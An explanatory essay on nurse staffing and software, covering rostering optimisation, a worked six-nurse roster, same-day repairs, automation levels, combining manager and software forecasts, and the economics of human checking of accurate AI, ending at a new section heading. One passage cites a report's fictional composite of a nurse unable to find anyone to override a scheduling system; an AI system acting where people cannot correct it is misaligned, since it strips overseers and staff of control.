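# Human Judgement and Automated Decisions in Health-Care Staffing

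## How nurse staffing is planned and what software does in it

Nurse staffing means deciding how many nurses a hospital employs, which of them work each shift, and where they go when the day doesn't match the plan. Nurses are a hospital's largest staff group, and patients suffer when a ward has too few of them. *Costs and consequences of using average demand to plan baseline nurse staffing* (Saville, Monks and colleagues, 2020) cites studies from England and the United States in which a patient's hazard of death rose by 2–3% for each day of low registered-nurse staffing. Overstaffing is also a problem, because nurses are scarce almost everywhere.

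Head nurses long did all this by hand on a grid, and many still do. Software has taken over parts of the job. It forecasts how many nurses a ward will need, builds rosters and suggests changes during the day. A nurse manager then usually approves what the software recommends or overrides it, which means changing it in any way or rejecting it. People have long asked how well managers and software each plan, and whether the two together do better than either alone. The evidence is scattered, and much of it predates the AI systems of 2026.

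### Posts, rosters and today's gaps

Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020), in *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, distinguish how many nurses to employ from how many to deploy on a shift, and note that published accounts often blur the two. Deployment includes both a plan made weeks ahead and the changes people make to it on the day, so staffing involves three decisions on very different timescales.

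The slowest decision is how many posts a ward has, which British hospitals call its establishment. This is set with the yearly budget, though NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Nursing and midwifery e-rostering* (2019) recommends a review every six months. The manager starts from the staffing level, meaning the number and mix of staff on the ward in a given shift, and calculates how many people the ward must employ to maintain it. Keeping one place filled day and night takes 168 hours of work a week. A nurse on three 12-hour shifts works 36 of them, so the place needs 4.7 nurses, or 5.8 if a fifth of paid time goes on holiday, sickness and training. Rostering guides call the allowance for this time away headroom.

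A ward's staffing level can come from professional judgement, which is an experienced nurse's assessment of how many staff the ward needs, or from a staffing tool. A staffing tool converts patient counts and scores for acuity (how ill patients are and how much nursing care they need) into a number of nurses or nursing hours. Most acute hospitals in England use the Safer Nursing Care Tool. The nurse in charge puts every patient into one of five categories, each with its own weight, every day for 20 days, and the average sets the number of posts. Other tools can produce very different staffing levels for the same patients.

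Wards with only enough nursing posts to meet average demand are often short of staff, and a good roster can't make up for the missing posts. Saville and colleagues simulated a year on 81 wards in four English hospital trusts, with posts set at that level, using data from 2017 and no machine learning. Even after the simulated hospitals had moved staff between wards and hired what temporary staff they could find, 32% of patient shifts (one patient on a ward for one shift) were more than 15% short of the nursing hours required.

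The roster is the plan of which named nurse works which shift. English trusts should publish it at least six weeks before it starts, and ideally twelve, under NHS England and NHS Improvement's *E-rostering the clinical workforce* (2019). *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a German study, reports that hospital wards typically plan four to ten weeks ahead. For the United States, *Scheduling Is Everything* (Stimpfel, Leep-Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes pen and paper, homemade spreadsheets, seniority rules for choosing holidays, and committees of staff nurses. The nurse manager, who is responsible for the budget, typically makes the final decision. Much can disrupt the plan in the weeks after the roster is published. Saville and colleagues assume that short-notice sickness alone removes 3% of registered nurses and 4%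 of assistants from their shifts.

Managers have to decide every shift which staff work where. Admissions and discharges change the number of patients within hours, a stable patient may soon need constant watching, and staff call in sick. To fill a gap, a manager can redeploy staff from another ward for the day, ask for overtime, call the hospital's own pool of temporary staff (the "bank" in the NHS) or pay an outside agency. Redeployment did very little in the simulation. With posts set to average demand, redeployed staff worked 0.6% of all hours, because wards rarely had staff to spare.

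Software can forecast, optimise, recommend or act, and products now exist for each. *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026) describes a product that forecasts hospital capacity and bottlenecks 72 hours ahead. Rollwagen and colleagues built a prototype that uses a neural network to forecast care demand and unplanned absences over 30 days. A separate, simpler set of rules then recommends single changes to the roster, and the planner accepts or declines each one. Researchers at the University of Southampton want to estimate nursing need directly from electronic patient records. For software that acts, *Trusted Health Acquires AI Scheduling Agent, ShiftOS* (Pennic, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the staffing company had bought an AI scheduling agent called Holly to automate hospital staffing. Product announcements like those from GE HealthCare and Trusted Health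 describe what the software is for, but they are not evidence that it works.

### The roster as a small optimisation problem

Optimisation has the longest history of the four. Researchers have published on the "nurse rostering problem" since the 1970s. The yes/no variable $x_{n,d,s}$ equals $1$ if nurse $n$ works shift $s$ on day $d$, and $0$ if not. A roster is then a string of ones and zeros, and the computer searches for a string that breaks no hard rule and has as few penalty points as possible.

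A widely used version of the nurse rostering problem comes from a research competition, described in *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015). Under its rules, a nurse works at most one shift a day, every shift has its minimum cover, nobody fills a role without the skill for it, and certain sequences, such as an early shift straight after a late one, are illegal. Breaking any other rule adds penalty points. A shift that a nurse asked not to work adds 10 points, and each nurse short of the *optimal* number, which is higher than the minimum, adds 30. A person had to decide that a missing nurse should count three times as much as an unwanted shift. One legal four-week sample roster scores 1,695 points, of which 240 are for eight missing nurses and 70 for seven unwanted shifts.

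Here is a case small enough to solve by hand. A ward has six nurses and plans Monday to Thursday. The day shift runs from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and needs two nurses; the night shift needs one. Amara, Ben, Chloe and Dan can take charge of a shift. Eve and Farid qualified recently and can't. Everyone works two shifts. Amara, Ben and Dan have asked for Thursday off, Eve and Farid for Tuesday off, and each missed request costs 10 points. The task is to minimise those points subject to:

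- **One shift a day:** $\sum_s x_{n,d,s} \le 1$ for every nurse and day.
- **Cover:** $\sum_n x_{n,d,\text{day}} \ge 2$ and $\sum_n x_{n,d,\text{night}} \ge 1$ for every day.
- **Skill:** $\sum_{n \in L} x_{n,d,s} \ge 1$ for every shift, where $L$ is the four nurses who can take charge.
- **Rest:** $x_{n,d,\text{night}} + x_{n,d+1,\text{day}} \le 1$, so nobody goes from a night straight into a day shift.
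- **Contract:** $\sum_{d,s} x_{n,d,s} = 2$ for every nurse.

Six nurses, four days and two shifts make 48 variables, which have about 281 trillion possible settings, nearly all of them illegal. Counting gets to the answer faster. The four days need twelve nurse-shifts and the contracts supply exactly twelve. Eight shifts each need somebody in charge, and the four experienced nurses supply exactly eight. Thursday uses two of those four, only Chloe hasn't asked for it off, and so at least one request fails. Eve and Farid have to fill the remaining place on every day shift, so one of them works Tuesday. No legal roster scores below 20, and this one scores 20:

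| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Night | Night | – | – |
| Ben | Day | Day | – | – |
| Chloe | – | – | Night | Night |
| Dan | – | – | Day | Day (wanted off) |
| Eve | Day | – | Day | – |
| Farid | – | Day (wanted off) | – | Day |

Real wards are bigger, and for years their size made rosters hard to compute. In *A Bayesian Optimisation Algorithm for the Nurse Scheduling Problem* (2008), a typical problem had 30 nurses and about 12,000 yes/no variables, and professional software left some cases unsolved after running overnight. In *Robust personnel rostering*, Doneda, Smet and colleagues (2024) solved four-week rosters for 35 nurses in half a second or less on average. The two papers formulate the problem differently, so their times aren't directly comparable, but computing time no longer seems to be the main obstacle for a single ward. *Optimization Helps Scheduling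 Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes* (2021) reports that in Toronto's care homes, most schedules that had taken managers up to tens of hours took 15 minutes.

Writing down the right rules remains hard. The University of Yamanashi Hospital in Japan has 760 nurses, and head nurses on its 19 wards make the rosters by hand. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (2025) describes an attempt to automate this with a logic-based solver. The team generated a roster, asked the head nurse which parts were unacceptable or looked unnatural, changed the formula, and repeated the process. Head nurses turned out to have knowledge that nobody had spelled out. The team now assumes its formula will always be incomplete, and lets head nurses edit the generated rosters.

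### A sick call at 5 a.m.

At 5 a.m. on Wednesday Dan rings in sick. His shift starts in two hours, and without him Eve is alone on the ward with nobody to take charge. This is ordinary bad luck. If each nurse has a 3% chance of missing a shift, a roster of twelve shifts has about a 31% chance of losing at least one. (That assumes independent absences. Real sickness clusters, as Griffiths and colleagues point out in their review, so quiet weeks and terrible weeks are both more common than the sum suggests.)

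Amara is already in the building, but she can't stay because her night shift ends at 7 a.m. and she has to rest. Farid is free and would bring the headcount up to the required number, but he can't take charge. Doneda and colleagues give relative costs for the other ways to fill the gap. If a day's wage is 100, overtime costs 150, an outside nurse costs 500, and a reserve shift, in which a nurse stays on call in case somebody drops out, costs 10 to hold. The bank nurse's ordinary wage in the table is an assumption, as is the full wage for a reserve nurse who comes in.

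| Repair | Extra pay | What else it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ben comes in on his day off | 150 | Third 12-hour day in a row, at two hours' notice |
| Chloe switches from Wednesday night to Wednesday day; Amara works a third night | 150 | Two people's plans change, though Amara has 14 hours' notice |
| A nurse moves over from another ward | 0 | The other ward is now short |
| A bank nurse comes in | 100 | There may be no one to be had |
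| An agency nurse comes in | 500 | The same risk, and a stranger to the ward |
| A reserve nurse comes in, if the roster had one | 110 | Somebody kept the day free for it |
| The ward runs short | 0 | Eve is alone, which breaks the cover and skill rules |

Saville and colleagues assume that a hospital short of nurses on a ward tries other wards first, then the bank, then an agency. The hospital that supplied their figures had a 5% to 45% chance of finding temporary cover at short notice, depending on the hour and the type of staff. Saville and colleagues also assume that redeployed and bank nurses get through 90% as much work as the ward's own staff, and agency nurses 75%.

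Judged on wages alone, running short ties for the best repair on the list. A formula therefore needs some way to prevent or discourage it, and researchers use different ones. The competition rules forbid cover below the minimum. *A branch-and-price approach for the nurse rostering problem with multiple units* (2023) allows it but applies a penalty. Doneda and colleagues assume an expensive outsider can always fill the gap. After Dan's phone call, if no outside help were available, a program that forbids short cover would find no permitted solution, while one that only penalises it would leave Eve alone.

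This morning's repair also affects Thursday. If Dan is still ill then, the only free nurses who can take charge are Amara and Ben, who both asked for the day off. The Chloe-and-Amara repair would also make Amara unavailable, leaving only Ben. A program that plans only for this morning doesn't account for this. No formula includes whether Ben will answer his phone at 5 a.m., though his manager may well know.

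Reserve shifts would make this much easier to manage, and forecasts could help planners decide when to schedule them. Doneda and colleagues studied how accurate such a forecast must be to beat a fixed rule like "one reserve nurse every day". They simulated predictions at chosen levels of accuracy rather than training a model. When any nurse could replace any other, even a fairly weak forecast beat the one-a-day rule. When skills differed, scheduling four reserve nurses every day worked better than using a *perfect* forecast of how many nurses would be absent. The program had filled the reserve shifts with the cheapest staff it could, and they can't stand in for a head nurse.

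### How much the software does by itself

Engineers use a scale of automation to rank how much of the work software does. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, but four steps are enough for staffing.

1. **Inform.** The software shows a forecast or a gap, and a person works out what to do.
2. **Recommend.** It proposes a repair or a change to the roster, and a person decides whether to make it.
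3. **Act on approval.** It prepares the whole thing and carries it out once a person says yes.
4. **Act unless stopped.** It books, moves or rosters staff by itself, and a person has a limited time to cancel.

If software needs approval to move a nurse, the ward's staffing stays the same when nobody answers its message. The big jump is to software that moves the nurse unless someone vetoes it, because the move then goes ahead even if nobody answers.

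Decisions about posts are low on the scale. Under the 2019 standards from NHS England and NHS Improvement, software can recommend a team's baseline numbers and skill mix, but the team leader should always review them. There are months to decide, so there is little reason to automate further. Rosters are at the approval level. Under the same standards, software should generate the roster automatically, but "a responsible individual must always check and approve" it, and the nursing guide calls for a second signature from somebody senior. These documents predate AI agents, but hospitals still use them. For example, the rostering policy of Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust cites the 2019 standards alongside guidance from 2024.

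Software for same-day staffing changes spans the whole scale. Some systems only show how each ward's staffing compares with its patients' acuity, while vendors now sell agents meant to do the staffing themselves. The case for letting software act is strongest here because there may be nobody available to approve a change at 5 a.m., but a mistake also reaches patients within hours.

A nurse can get a scheduling system's decision overridden only if someone within reach has the authority and the login to do it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, opens with a nurse who works a night she had asked not to work, after spending the week looking for anyone on staff who could override the system. The nurse is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how often it happens.

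### What counts as a better schedule

Wages are the easiest thing to measure about a roster. Cover, the match between staff present and staff required, is the next easiest, but errors in the staffing tool that sets the requirement also distort this measure. Patient harm matters most and is the hardest to trace to a roster. Other measures are fairness between nurses and stability, meaning how rarely a roster changes after publication.

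These can conflict even when the wards and the data are the same. *Beyond ratios* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2021) reused the simulation of English wards to compare three plans, all with limited temporary staff. The cost and death figures below come from that paper and are relative to the standard plan. The cover figures come from Saville and colleagues.

| | Lean: 80% of average demand | Standard: average demand | High: enough for 90% of days |
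|---|---|---|---|
| Staff cost | −10.8% | – | +5.5% |
| Deaths | +8.3% | – | −4.5% |
| Patient shifts over 15% short | 65% | 32% | 21% |
| Patient shifts over 15% overstaffed | under 1% | 4% | just under 10% |

The lean plan looks best when plans are judged on wages or idle nurses, and the high plan when they are judged on deaths or staffing gaps, even if all the calculations are correct. The death figures call for some caution because they are modelled, not observed. The model applies estimates from one hospital's patients to simulated shortages. Moving from the standard to the high plan costs £8,653 per life saved on the central estimate and £27,030 at the cautious end. I would trust the direction of the result more than its exact size.

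The total score doesn't show whether a roster is fair. If Ben and Dan swap weeks in the six-nurse roster, the score is still 20, but now Ben loses his Thursday. That difference matters to Dan, particularly if he lost last month's request too. Stimpfel and colleagues interviewed 16 nurses and nurse managers at one American medical centre. One nurse said that managers read down the grid's columns to see whether each shift has enough people, while the nurse reads along the row, where three consecutive nights may mean a day lost to migraine.

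In the experiments by Doneda and colleagues, rosters with few reserve shifts were the cheapest on publication and the most expensive after absences and repairs. A comparison that ends on publication day will therefore favour rosters that are easily disrupted by absences. Reserve shifts also burden nurses, because being on call is wearing whether or not they are called in.

Hospitals buying software should ask which of these measures it was built to improve. Vitalize, a start-up that raised $31 million in October 2026, describes its product as "air traffic control" for hospitals. Landi (2026), in *Vitalize secures $31M to scale AI-powered operating system for hospital staffing*, lists less reliance on overtime and agency labour among the product's aims. That is a reasonable aim, but a hospital can also cut its agency bill by leaving shifts understaffed, and most of the lean plan's savings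 in the 2021 simulation came from doing so.

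## When a manager's override should improve a schedule

An override is worth making only if it improves the ward's result on whichever measure the hospital has chosen. Finding out how often managers' overrides do this requires data, but the conditions under which an override would help can mostly be worked out with arithmetic.

### Formulas, experts and the broken leg

Psychologists debated whether to trust human judgement or formulas long before hospitals had rostering software. When the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, about 20 studies had compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. In every study, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, although many of the equations were far from the best possible. In one study of psychiatric patients, the equation used the same kind of vague impressions as the staff,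 which suggests that the staff noticed the right things but combined them badly.

Most later studies had similar results. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, by Pollock, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, in which Meehl counted 136 studies from many fields and said that no more than 5% of them favoured the clinician over the formula. The formulas were mostly simple equations and tables, far cruder than modern forecasting software. Meehl was writing about clinical predictions, not staffing, so his results don't prove anything about wards, but they are a good reason to start from the software's number and ask what would justify overriding it.

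Meehl also supplied the best-known justification for overriding a formula. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) retells his example of a formula that predicts who will go to the cinema. However accurate the formula is on average, anyone who knows that a person has a broken leg can predict that they will stay at home. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include them. The review suggests that the equivalent in sales forecasting might be a supply shortage or a planned promotion. On a ward, it might be plumbing work that will close six beds on Thursday. Economists use the term private information for relevant facts like these that the manager knows but the software lacks.

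A manager can see exceptions everywhere, including where there are none. Suppose the software's typical error is one nurse and the manager's is 1.5, where typical error means the square root of the average squared error, so big misses count for more. If a bed closure puts the software out by a further three nurses, using the manager's figure instead cuts the average squared error from 10 to 2.25. If the closure turns out to be a rumour, the same override raises the average squared error from 1 to 2.25. Because the gain from a real exception is much larger than the loss from a false one, overriding reduces the average squared error overall if more than about one alarm in seven is real.

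If the hidden fact changes the number of nurses needed by only one, the software's average squared error is 2 and the manager's is still 2.25. Replacing the software's figure with hers then makes the plan slightly worse, even when every alarm is real. The manager should instead keep the software's figure and add or subtract one nurse for the hidden fact. This uses what she knows and keeps the software's estimate of everything else.

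Some laboratory evidence suggests that people handle this sort of fact well. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes a 1998 experiment in which business students forecast a series of numbers with the help of rumours about where it was heading. They made good use of correct rumours and quickly spotted incorrect ones, though a false rumour made them distrust the next few. When the extra information was numerical, people used it poorly and didn't learn to give it more weight. Forecasting with rumours is very different from staffing a ward, but the pattern fits Meehl's example.

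### How much weight the manager's number deserves

On most days, a manager who disagrees with the scheduling software can't point to any one fact that it has missed. For example, the software might recommend six nurses when she looks at the ward and thinks it needs nine. Should her professional judgement count at all if it is usually less accurate than the software?

John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the answer for forecasts in general in 1969, and Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review the half-century of research that followed. Call the software's typical error $a$ and the manager's $m$. The correlation between their errors, $r$, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and close to 1 if the two nearly always miss in the same direction. Assume that neither is consistently too high or too low. If the manager's number gets weight $w$ and the software's gets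 $1-w$, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

$$V(w) = (1-w)^2a^2 + w^2m^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,a\,m.$$

Plotted against $w$, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

$$-2(1-w)a^2 + 2wm^2 + 2(1-2w)\,r\,a\,m = 0.$$

Collecting the terms in $w$ gives the best weight on the manager:

$$w = \frac{a^2 - r\,a\,m}{a^2 + m^2 - 2\,r\,a\,m}.$$

The table below shows the formula's results for $a = 1$ nurse and $m = 1.5$. The software alone has an error of 1.00 in every row, and the manager alone has an error of 1.50.

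| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the manager | Error with the best weight | Error with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 0.88 | 1.22 |

A manager who is less accurate than the software still helps if their errors are independent. Some of her mistakes cancel some of the software's, and the error falls by 17%. In the six-or-nine case, the best estimate is just under seven. This is called complementarity, which means that the person and the software do better together than either does alone.

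A manager who replaces the software's six nurses with nine gives her own judgement a weight of 1 instead of the formula's 0.31, although her typical error is 50% larger than the software's. So she can have useful knowledge, use it honestly, and still make the plan worse by overriding. The exception is a day when the software is much less accurate, such as the day of the bed closure, when its typical error is about 3.2 nurses and the formula gives her judgement a weight of 0.82.

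When the correlation between the manager's errors and the software's is 2/3, her forecast adds nothing, and a plain average of the two is less accurate than the software alone. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, gives the general rule that both weights are positive only if the correlation is below the smaller error divided by the larger, which here is 1 divided by 1.5. Above that point, the best weight on the manager's forecast is negative. Her errors are then mostly the software's errors enlarged, so if her forecast is above the software's, the truth is probably below both. No hospital should use a negative weight to staff a ward, because nobody can measure the correlation well enough.

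This approach depends on weights that are difficult to estimate accurately. Wang and colleagues report that plain averages are very hard to beat in practice, even though better weights usually exist according to the formula. Claeskens and colleagues explain that forecasters have to estimate the weights from past data, and the noise in these estimates can add more error than the better weights remove. Their numerical illustration uses weights estimated from 30 observations, about as many as a ward's day shifts supply in a month.

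For a ward, this favours a simple rule over a finely tuned one. In the example, always moving a quarter of the way from the software's number to the manager's gives errors of 0.84, 0.94 and 1.04 at the first three correlations in the table. That is close to the best possible at low correlations and only slightly worse than using the software alone at 2/3. The plain average is a riskier default because it beats the software alone only when the correlation is below 0.25.

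All of this applies whatever kind of software produced the forecast, though newer systems change the size of $a$ and perhaps of $r$.

### What both of them already know

The correlation depends largely on whether the manager and the software work from the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this with a pool of equally informative clues. The person has some of them, the AI has some, and each takes the average. In a model like this, the correlation reaches 2/3 exactly when every clue the manager has is also in the software's data. If she is going only on the patient list and the acuity scores, and the software has both, her estimate adds nothing, even if she is an excellent nurse with 20 years on the ward.

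A manager may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose she wants an extra nurse because four patients are very sick, and the software recommends one because of the same four patients. She treats the recommendation as independent confirmation and books two extra nurses. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect, and they work out when it cancels the benefit of the advice.

Whether an AI's advice improves a person's decisions depends on the share of the AI's clues that she already has. Even weak advice helps if she has less than half of them, but if she has more than half, weak advice makes her decisions worse, and the AI has to reach a certain accuracy before its advice is worth showing to her. In one case, her own clues are worth as much as the background knowledge she starts with, and she already has two thirds of the AI's clues. She and the AI together then do better than either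 alone only if the AI's precision (one divided by the squared error) is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times hers. Above that range, the AI does better without her. If she has more than three quarters of the AI's clues, the range disappears.

These are theorems about one particular bias, and Amin and colleagues did not test them on people. A rational person who knew about the overlap would never do worse with the advice than without it. The result still matters for hospitals buying software, because a more accurate product won't necessarily help a manager much. It may have improved only on things she could already see. The overlap also changes when the software's data change. If a hospital connects its sickness phone line to the staffing software, the software gains some information that only the manager had, which weakens the case for letting her override it.

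### A manager who is aiming at something else

The manager may agree entirely with the forecast and still want a different number of nurses. A gap between her number and actual need may therefore not be an error, although we have treated every such gap as one so far.

Suppose the software forecasts that a shift will need six nurses, and the forecast is as good as anyone could make it. The real requirement is four with a probability of 10%, five with 20%, six with 40%, seven with 20% and eight with 10%. Being one nurse short costs three times as much as having one too many. Counting the cost of one spare nurse as 1, the expected costs are:

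| Nurses on the shift | Cost of shortages | Cost of spare nurses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A manager who changes the software's six to seven makes the right decision on cost, even though six is the right forecast of average need. Anyone scoring her against average need would record the override as a mistake, because seven has nearly twice the squared error of six.

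There is a general rule behind the table. Add another nurse as long as the chance of needing her, times the cost of a shortage, is larger than the chance of not needing her, times the cost of a spare. If a shortage costs $c_s$ and a spare costs $c_o$, the right staffing level covers demand on this fraction of shifts:

$$\frac{c_s}{c_s + c_o}.$$

If a missing nurse costs three times as much as a spare one, the fraction is three quarters, so the target is the 75th percentile of demand rather than the mean. By the same rule, the high plan in the English ward simulation, which provides enough staff on 90% of days, is right if a missing nurse costs nine times as much as a spare one.

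Setting staffing levels before demand is known is a version of the newsvendor problem, named after the street seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. *Nurse staffing under demand uncertainty reduce costs and enhance patient safety* applies it to permanent staffing, with unequal costs for over- and understaffing and data from hospitals in Chicago and Augusta. In *Nursevendor Problem*, Green, Savin and Savva (2013) studied records from the emergency department of a large urban hospital and found a pattern of absence consistent with nurses avoiding shifts they expect to be heavy. If that's right, scheduling fewer nurses makes absences more likely, and a forecast that treats absence as random will recommend too few people. An experienced manager may add a nurse for this reason without ever having put it into words.

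Unequal costs also violate the weighting formula's assumption that errors in either direction are equally bad. Wang and colleagues cite work by Graham Elliott and Allan Timmermann showing that the best weights depend strongly on how unequal the costs are.

A different goal isn't necessarily a better one, because the same override can help the manager's ward and hurt the hospital. She hears every complaint about a short shift on her own ward but may hear nothing about the shortage next door. If another ward needs the seventh nurse, keeping that nurse as a spare causes a shortage there. A spare nurse then does about as much harm as a shortage on her own ward, so the right target drops back to six, the middle of the range.

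The best fix is usually to change the software's target. If everyone agrees that being one nurse short is three times as bad as having one too many, the software can recommend the 75th percentile of forecast demand every day, and managers can use overrides only for things that aren't in its data.

### The price of changing the plan

A roster that is better on paper may still not be worth switching to. The planner should change an existing plan only if

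$$\text{expected cost of the old plan} - \text{expected cost of the new plan} > \text{cost of making the change}.$$

If a spare nurse costs a day's wage, the seventh nurse in the table above saves 0.2 of a day's wage. That saving is worth having when the planner is drawing up the roster and nobody has made any plans yet. On the day before the shift, the seventh nurse would be on overtime, which costs half a day's wage more than an ordinary shift at the relative prices that Doneda and colleagues use. Adding her then makes a net loss of 0.3, even before counting her lost day off or the childcare she has to find. The forecast and the manager are the same in both cases, but adding the nurse is worthwhile only when the roster is being drawn up.

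Small updates cause a related problem. A forecast recalculated every hour will sometimes switch back and forth between six nurses and seven. If the software ignores the disruption that changes cause, it will recommend sending a nurse to another ward at nine, bringing her back at ten and sending her away again at eleven. Although each recommendation is correct given the latest forecast, following all three would be absurd, and a manager who ignores them is applying the inequality by instinct.

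When a manager overrides scheduling software to avoid changing published shifts, the software's advice isn't better than her judgement, because it leaves out the disruption to staff that she is considering. If she does this often, her adherence, the share of recommendations she follows unchanged, will be low. An analyst might mistake this for algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it performs better than one's own judgement. The hospital can account for the disruption by adding a penalty to the program for every change to a published shift. Somebody has to choose the size of that penalty, though, and hospitals have much better records of overtime pay than of how shift changes disrupt employees' weekends.

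Forecasts improve as the shift approaches, which is a reason to delay booking, but available bank nurses may find other work in the meantime. A manager who knows that the bank usually has no nurses left by Friday afternoon has a good reason to book on Thursday, even with a less accurate forecast.

### Why checking gets harder to sustain

Most of the overrides discussed so far in this section come from managers who already have information to add. Hospitals also expect managers to catch the software's mistakes, which requires checking its schedules for errors. Managers have less reason to check as the software improves.

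Suppose it takes five minutes to check a recommendation properly. If one in ten is wrong, a manager finds a mistake every 50 minutes of checking, on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, each mistake takes more than eight hours to find. If one in a thousand is wrong, it takes about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks that a nurse manager needs for other work.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what this means for pay in a preprint of December 2025, "The human-AI contracting paradox". The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Say a hospital pays a bonus $R$ for every staffing decision that turns out right. The software is wrong with probability $p$, and a careful check catches every error. A manager who approves everything unread gets the bonus with probability $1-p$. Checking raises that to 1, so it is worth $pR$ to her. If the effort of checking is worth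 £2, she will check only if

$$R \ge \frac{£2}{p}.$$

The bonus must be at least £20 if one recommendation in ten is wrong, £200 if one in a hundred is wrong, and £2,000 if one in a thousand is wrong. Because nearly every decision is right, the hospital pays the bonus nearly every time.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, with Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. If pay rises in proportion to measured accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows at least as fast as $1/p$. Under more elaborate schemes that still base pay only on how often the final answers are right, the cost also rises without limit as $p$ approaches zero, although the proven minimum grows more slowly. Random spot checks of the manager's decisions have the same weakness, because they turn up the same rare errors.

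Nurse managers are motivated by professional duty and care for their patients rather than a bonus for each correct roster, but much the same reasoning applies. If we replace the bonus with how much a manager minds a badly staffed shift, the benefit of one more check is still that amount times $p$. A conscientious manager with a sick patient in front of her may be right to approve the recommendation unread, which is a problem if the hospital is counting on her to read it.

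Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* summarises how Bastani and Cachon expect organisations to respond to this problem. They may hold back from adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. All three responses can be rational, but they give up some of what people and software could achieve together.

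One way to reduce the time managers spend finding mistakes is to use software that makes them in predictable situations. Suppose a system is wrong on 1% of shifts, and all of those errors fall in the 5% of shifts that follow a bank holiday. One in five recommendations for those shifts is then wrong. If each check takes five minutes, a manager who checks only those shifts finds a mistake every 25 minutes on average, compared with about every eight hours when checking all shifts.

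Yin and colleagues propose that the organisation replace a small share of the AI's outputs with deliberate errors and pay a bonus for each one the person catches. The incentive to check then depends on how many errors the organisation plants, not on how many the AI makes. In the example above, if one recommendation in 20 is a planted error and catching it earns £40, checking each recommendation is worth an average of £2 to the person, whether the software is wrong once in a hundred times or once in a million. The organisation can expect to pay at most £2 per recommendation in bonuses.

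Yin and colleagues developed the idea for people who label data, where a wrong label harms nobody during the test. A hospital would have to withdraw every planted recommendation before a nurse acted on it. The planted recommendations would also have to be plainly wrong, such as a night shift with nobody qualified to take charge, because nobody knows the correct number of nurses for most shifts. Mistakes that managers have already corrected would be a safer source, and Yin and colleagues suggest these too.

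*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by Lu and Tomlin in which giving managers a prediction machine can reduce the effort they put into their own forecasts. If a manager stops walking the ward and starts from the software's number, she has less private information and her errors become more like the software's. The correlation in the weighting formula then rises, and her overrides lose value even if she makes just as many. The same paper cites work by Guan and colleagues showing that the machine with the highest accuracy on its own may not give the best results once people respond to it.

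### Predictions a hospital could test

A hospital can test whether its managers have information the software lacks without first measuring their accuracy. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that an expert can predict badly and still know something the algorithm doesn't. A manager may routinely ask for two nurses too many, but if she asks for even more on the days that turn out busy, her requests are still useful. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) provides a way to calculate this. The hospital groups shifts that look identical in the software's data, and therefore get the same recommendation, then checks whether need was higher on the shifts where the manager wanted more staff. If there is no relationship, her requests get a weight of zero for that group.

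The weak point is measuring "need" afterwards, since acuity scores have errors of their own and the nurse doing the scoring may know what the manager wanted. With a reasonable measure, the arguments above make these predictions:

1. **Overrides with a specific reason beat overrides without one.** If managers record why they changed a recommendation, the changes that cite a fact missing from the software's data should bring staffing closer to need. Changes that cite general experience should do much less, or make it worse.
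2. **Small overrides help less than large ones.** A fact worth one nurse barely exceeds the noise in the manager's own estimate. This prediction fails if managers adjust the software's number instead of replacing it, in which case small overrides should help too.
3. **Moving part of the way beats moving all the way** when manager and software disagree and nobody can say why.
4. **Managers add more if they write down their own number first.** Those who see the recommendation before making an estimate should have errors closer to the software's.
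5. **New data reduce the value of overrides.** After a hospital connects sick calls or bed closures to the software, overrides should improve staffing less than before, even with the same managers.
6. **Upward overrides become rarer when the target changes.** If managers add nurses because shortages cost more, most of those additions should stop once the software recommends the 75th percentile. If managers keep adding a nurse to the new number, they were either padding or putting an even higher price on shortages.
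7. **Late overrides that reject small changes save money**, once the comparison includes overtime and disruption. The same rejections should save little or nothing while the roster is still a draft.
8. **Managers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.** Over-reliance, which is accepting advice that is wrong and that a check could have caught, should therefore increase after a software upgrade. It should increase less where the hospital plants errors or tells managers which shifts the software handles badly.

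## Computed schedules compared with schedules made by hand

Software can be tested against managers by having it schedule a period that people have already scheduled, then comparing the two schedules. The software does better in most such comparisons, but several use a fixed template or another formula as the baseline instead of a manager's decision.

### Hartford Hospital's emergency department

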